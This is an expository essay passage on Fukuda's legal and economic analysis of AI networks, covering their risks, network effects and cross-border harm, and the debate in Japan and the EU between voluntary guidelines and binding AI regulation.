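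### Two meanings of ethics

Fukuda's own approach is easiest to follow in his talk of 15 December 2018, given at a conference on what it means to be human in an age of AI. He had to explain why the conference needed a session on law and economics, and he began by distinguishing two meanings of "ethics" in discussions of AI.

Fukuda distinguished two questions about AI. The first is how people should live once they can use it. He left this to philosophy, anthropology, education and similar fields, and hoped that countries would come to share the results. The second is how people should behave when they develop or use AI. Some of these rules of conduct belong to a particular field, while others apply in every field. The OECD was then working on general guidelines for conduct, following Japan's proposal to the G7.

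Fukuda thought that rules of conduct should take account of AI's technical and economic features, increase its benefits and limit its harms. Such rules are close to law and policy, which in his view shape the foundations of an AI-based civilisation. Anyone asking how people should live in such a civilisation therefore needs to understand its law and economics too.

### From AI system to AI network

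He then argued that most AI systems would end up connected to others. An AI system takes in data and produces an output, and machine learning improves as it receives more data. Operators therefore have good reason to connect their AI systems to data sources and to other systems that can use the output. Fukuda accepted that some AI systems would still work alone.

The need for data is the weaker half of this argument, because a model trained on huge amounts of data can often run afterwards on an unconnected device. The need to deliver output is a more lasting reason to connect. For example, a traffic forecast is of little use unless it reaches drivers or traffic lights.

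In Fukuda's account, an AI network consists of an AI system, its communications network and the other systems that people use with it through that network. Several connected AI networks that people use as a unit also count as a single AI network. The 2016 study group defined its subject as communications networks with AI as a component, whereas Fukuda starts with the AI system and expressly includes the machines it works with.

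This breadth helps him describe harm that no single machine causes, but it makes it hard to tell where an AI network ends. Almost any online AI service could be part of a very large network with many owners. His term "AI network service" is easier to use in law. It means a service that lets other people use the functions of an AI system over a communications network, whether or not they pay, so there is an identifiable provider and user, as in telecommunications law. Fukuda expected most people to use AI through such services, offered by platform companies and other providers, instead of building their own networks.

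He divided AI networking into three kinds of linkage:

1. AI systems link with systems that contain no AI. In 2018 this was already spreading quickly.
2. AI systems link with other AI systems, and AI networks with other AI networks. He expected this to develop later.
3. AI networks link with the human body, including the sense organs, limbs and brain.

As these links spread, he expected people to deal more often with other people's AI agents, and the agents to deal with each other.

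Fukuda also distinguished the "use" (利用) of an AI network from the "application" (活用) of its output. Use means putting data in and getting a result, and application means doing something with that result. Use raises questions about the network itself, many of them familiar from telecommunications law, while application raises questions specific to each field, such as medicine or transport.

A wristband that detects when an elderly person falls can serve as an illustration, though the example is not Fukuda's. The band sends readings to an AI system in a data centre, which alerts the city's ambulance service. The band, the communications network, the AI system and the ambulance service's computers form an AI network, and the company selling the alerts provides an AI network service. The band links AI with the body. If the ambulance service has its own AI for assigning vehicles, the network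 also links two AI systems. Sending readings and receiving an alert count as "use", and dispatching an ambulance counts as "application".

### The risks

The first two risks in the talk are opacity and loss of control. Fukuda was thinking of AI systems that keep learning after people start using them. New data change their outputs irreversibly, until even the developers may be unable to predict, understand, check or control them.

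This applies less directly to AI models that a company trains, releases and leaves unchanged until the next version, but these can still be opaque and behave unexpectedly when they work with other systems. In his 2022 research profile, Fukuda gives such interaction as his example of loss of control. This example does not depend on continuous learning, so it covers more of today's AI.

Other risks come from the variety of systems and people on a network. Old and new AI systems, with different purposes and different training data, operate side by side. Some users know much less than others, and many supply data without realising it. Fukuda listed these further causes of harm:

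- faults in parts of the network;
- errors or bias in the data;
- conflicts between the purposes of different AI networks;
- mistakes by the people operating them;
- cyberattacks, and users' failure to install updates;
- users' loss of control over their data, and uses of the data that they did not expect;
- deliberate manipulation of the output.

Conflicts of purpose are the most distinctive risk, because they can cause harm even when every system works as its designers intended. In the wristband example, the company might set its AI to call for help whenever someone may have fallen, while the ambulance service sets its own to keep vehicles free for the worst emergencies. Each setting is reasonable, but together they could flood the service with doubtful calls and delay help for someone who has really fallen.

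The computer scientist Makoto Nagao raised a similar problem in slides on the communications ministry's website, *AIネットワーク化の本質と将来* ("The nature and future of AI networking"). He asked whether AI systems with competing purposes would cooperate, fight or bargain strategically, and feared that a powerful one could dominate the world. Fukuda claimed only that networks with conflicting aims could become hard to coordinate.

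His 2022 profile adds risks to personal autonomy and democracy, such as "filter bubbles", in which selective information manipulates people's decisions and feelings, and government decisions that become opaque because officials use AI. The 2016 study group had already listed risks of both kinds. Newer official lists also reflect generative AI. Version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business covers false output, excessive reliance on AI, job losses and environmental risks, according to the communications ministry's 2025 white paper.

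### Network effects

Fukuda used network effects to explain why benefits, risks and market concentration can grow together. An AI network can become more useful to each user as more people and systems join it. Machine learning can add a data-driven network effect, in which more users supply more data, and the data improve the AI and attract more users.

He welcomed these benefits but saw that they could draw users and data towards a few AI networks, especially general-purpose platforms. He also pointed to a "negative network effect", in which risks grow as more systems and users connect. For example, five connected systems form ten possible pairs, and ten form 45. Each pair might do something useful, but it might also pass on a fault or an attack.

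In the wristband illustration, the company records more falls as more people wear the device, so it can train a better detector and win more customers. Rivals with fewer records find it harder to catch up. More ambulance services also depend on one supplier, so a bad update affects more people.

Making rivals connect their systems, as with interconnection in telecommunications, could spread the benefits without putting everyone on one company's network. But it would not reduce the negative network effect, because faults could also pass between companies. A policy that helps competition may therefore need stronger security rules alongside it.

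How serious the concentration becomes depends on the market. Each addition of data may improve a model less than the last, and a rival may find a better method or another source of data. Fukuda described the data-driven cycle as a tendency, so it is a reason to watch for market power but does not prove that a company has it. A sensible next step would be to apply Hayashi's 2007 test for platforms, which is whether innovation can overcome network effects.

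### Risks that cross borders

Fukuda told the conference that the benefits and risks of AI networks could cross national borders immediately. Customs officers cannot stop a risk that arrives through a communications network the way they can stop dangerous goods. He inferred that separate national laws might not contain such risks. Sudo had used similar reasoning in 2017 to support non-binding international guidelines.

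The argument fits a risk like a faulty update, which could reach wristbands in many countries within minutes. It fits less well when an employer in Osaka rejects an applicant because of a biased output. The decision and the harm both happen in Japan, even if the AI runs abroad, so Japanese law can deal with the employer.

Countries can also regulate the companies that want to do business there, without stopping anything at the border. In his slides *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* (2023) ("AI regulation in the EU, United States and China, and what IT companies need to do"), the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe explains how the EU's draft AI law would have applied to Japanese companies doing AI business in the EU. Serious violations could have cost them 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the authorities could have forced products off the market.

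Sanbe also describes a British case that did not depend on any special AI law. A court found that the police's use of face recognition supplied by a Japanese company was unlawful under British law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The national court could judge how the police used the technology even though it came from abroad.

Fukuda's point is strongest when the supplier has no staff, assets or important customers in the country where the harm occurs. A penalty also cannot stop damage that has already spread. Lawyers are still working out how far national rules should reach. Nagoya University's *Papers* lists a 2024 article by Hayashi on applying such rules to digital services from abroad.

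The argument therefore supports international cooperation, but does not establish whether the rules should be binding, since countries can cooperate on either binding or voluntary rules.

### Benefits, acceptance and inclusion

In the 2017 book, Fukuda and his co-editors took the Wisdom Network Society as their goal. A year later, he started from sustainable development and proposed three aims for law and policy: enriching the benefits of AI networking for society, ensuring that people accept it, and including everyone in a society that relies on it.

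Fukuda distinguished the benefits to individual users from the wider benefits that follow for society. A wearer of the wristband gets help sooner, and the city might also have fewer serious injuries to treat. He expected AI networks to adjust services in real time across distance, which could create new kinds of business and bring separate industries together. Because what counts as a benefit depends on the field, he left much of the detail to each field's specialists.

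Acceptance matters because people who fear the risks may reject AI networks altogether and lose the benefits. Fukuda wanted measures to keep harm within reasonable limits and contain the damage if a problem spread, rather than simply persuading people to accept the networks. Some of these measures would vary by field, but common rules would also be necessary because industries were merging and risks could move between them.

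Fukuda's concern for inclusion follows from his view that AI networks would change society. As more products and public systems are designed on the assumption that everyone can use AI, people who cannot may be unable to take part in ordinary life. If ambulance services came to rely on wristbands, for example, a person without one might wait longer for help.

For this reason, Fukuda called for access on suitable terms to AI networks and services that society finds essential. In his view, everyone should be able to use the service they want, safely and without worry, at an affordable and fair price that reflects its functions and cost. He also wanted policymakers to protect fair competition, because AI networks and data could become concentrated in a few hands.

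This is close to the law he had studied for years, although an interconnection duty mainly protects rival operators and his proposal is mainly for users. Someone must still decide which AI networks are essential, and a service may gain or lose that status within a few years when markets change quickly. If a price that covers costs is more than poorer users can afford, regulating the price alone is not enough, and users or providers may need a subsidy.

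He added that many existing laws assume nobody is using an AI network, so governments would need to adjust them. He again distinguished the work each field could do for itself from the general work needed where boundaries between fields were disappearing.

### Guidelines or binding rules

By 2022 Fukuda was paying more attention to the limits of voluntary guidance. In his research profile, he observes that the international guidelines on using AI are non-binding, which leaves open how to make them effective. They also do not cover the whole process of building and using AI networks. He notes that the EU was considering legal rules that would vary with the level of risk in each field, and one of his research questions is whether such rules are suitable.

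Fukuda's emphasis had changed since 2018, when he warned that separate national laws might fail. The two concerns are compatible, since national rules can be too narrow and international guidelines too weak, and he did not choose between them in the profile. He wrote that some of his findings had influenced discussions at the communications ministry and Japan's contributions to the OECD, but did not say which.

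His idea of an AI network reveals a difficulty with rules graded by risk, because a device's risk can change with its place in the network even if the device stays the same. The wristband might be a low-risk fitness product until an ambulance service starts relying on it. A regulator would then need to reassess it and decide whether the wristband company, the ambulance service or both should carry the new duties.

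Sanbe made a direct case for binding law in February 2023, when he spoke to a Japanese business association. He was an invited professor at the same Osaka centre as Fukuda. The EU proposal he described had four levels:

| Level of risk | Example | Rule in the EU proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Government scoring of citizens that leads to unfair treatment | Ban |
| High | AI in medical devices or hiring | Checks before sale, risk management, records and human oversight |
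| Limited | Chatbots | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Most other AI | No new binding rule; voluntary codes encouraged |

He argued mainly that clear rules can help innovation. He expected the public to reject driverless cars and the industry to collapse if one hit a pedestrian and nobody knew who was responsible. He also thought that a clear law might have steered the Japanese face-recognition company away from the British police and towards customers it could lawfully serve. Rules similar to those of Europe and America would make it easier for Japanese companies to export and for foreign ones to invest in Japan.

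Sanbe did not want law to replace guidelines, because he thought legislation alone would leave gaps. He also argued that a system based only on soft law was impossible because existing laws already applied to AI. This second point weakens his driverless-car example, since existing liability law may already cover at least part of it. It also means that legislators have to decide where existing law falls short before they add to it.

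Sanbe and Fukuda agreed that public acceptance depends on controlling risk. Sanbe was confident that doing so required new binding rules in some areas, while Fukuda was still asking whether such rules would be suitable.

Part of Sanbe's argument no longer holds. He presented the EU, the United States and Canada as moving in the same direction, and expected Congress to pass a privacy bill that would also cover AI. Congress did not pass it, and Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. The EU did pass its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages.

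Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 2025. It provides for a national plan and guidelines but does not fine companies that fail to follow them. In a resolution attached to the bill, the upper house asked the government to consider both the benefits of adopting AI and ways to minimise its risks. It also called for research on AI alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes.

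The industry ministry, METI, published version 1.2 of the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026 (METI, 2026). Japan has therefore stayed closer to the non-binding approach that Fukuda presented as an official in 2016 than to Sanbe's proposal, and the enforcement problem Fukuda raised in 2022 remains.
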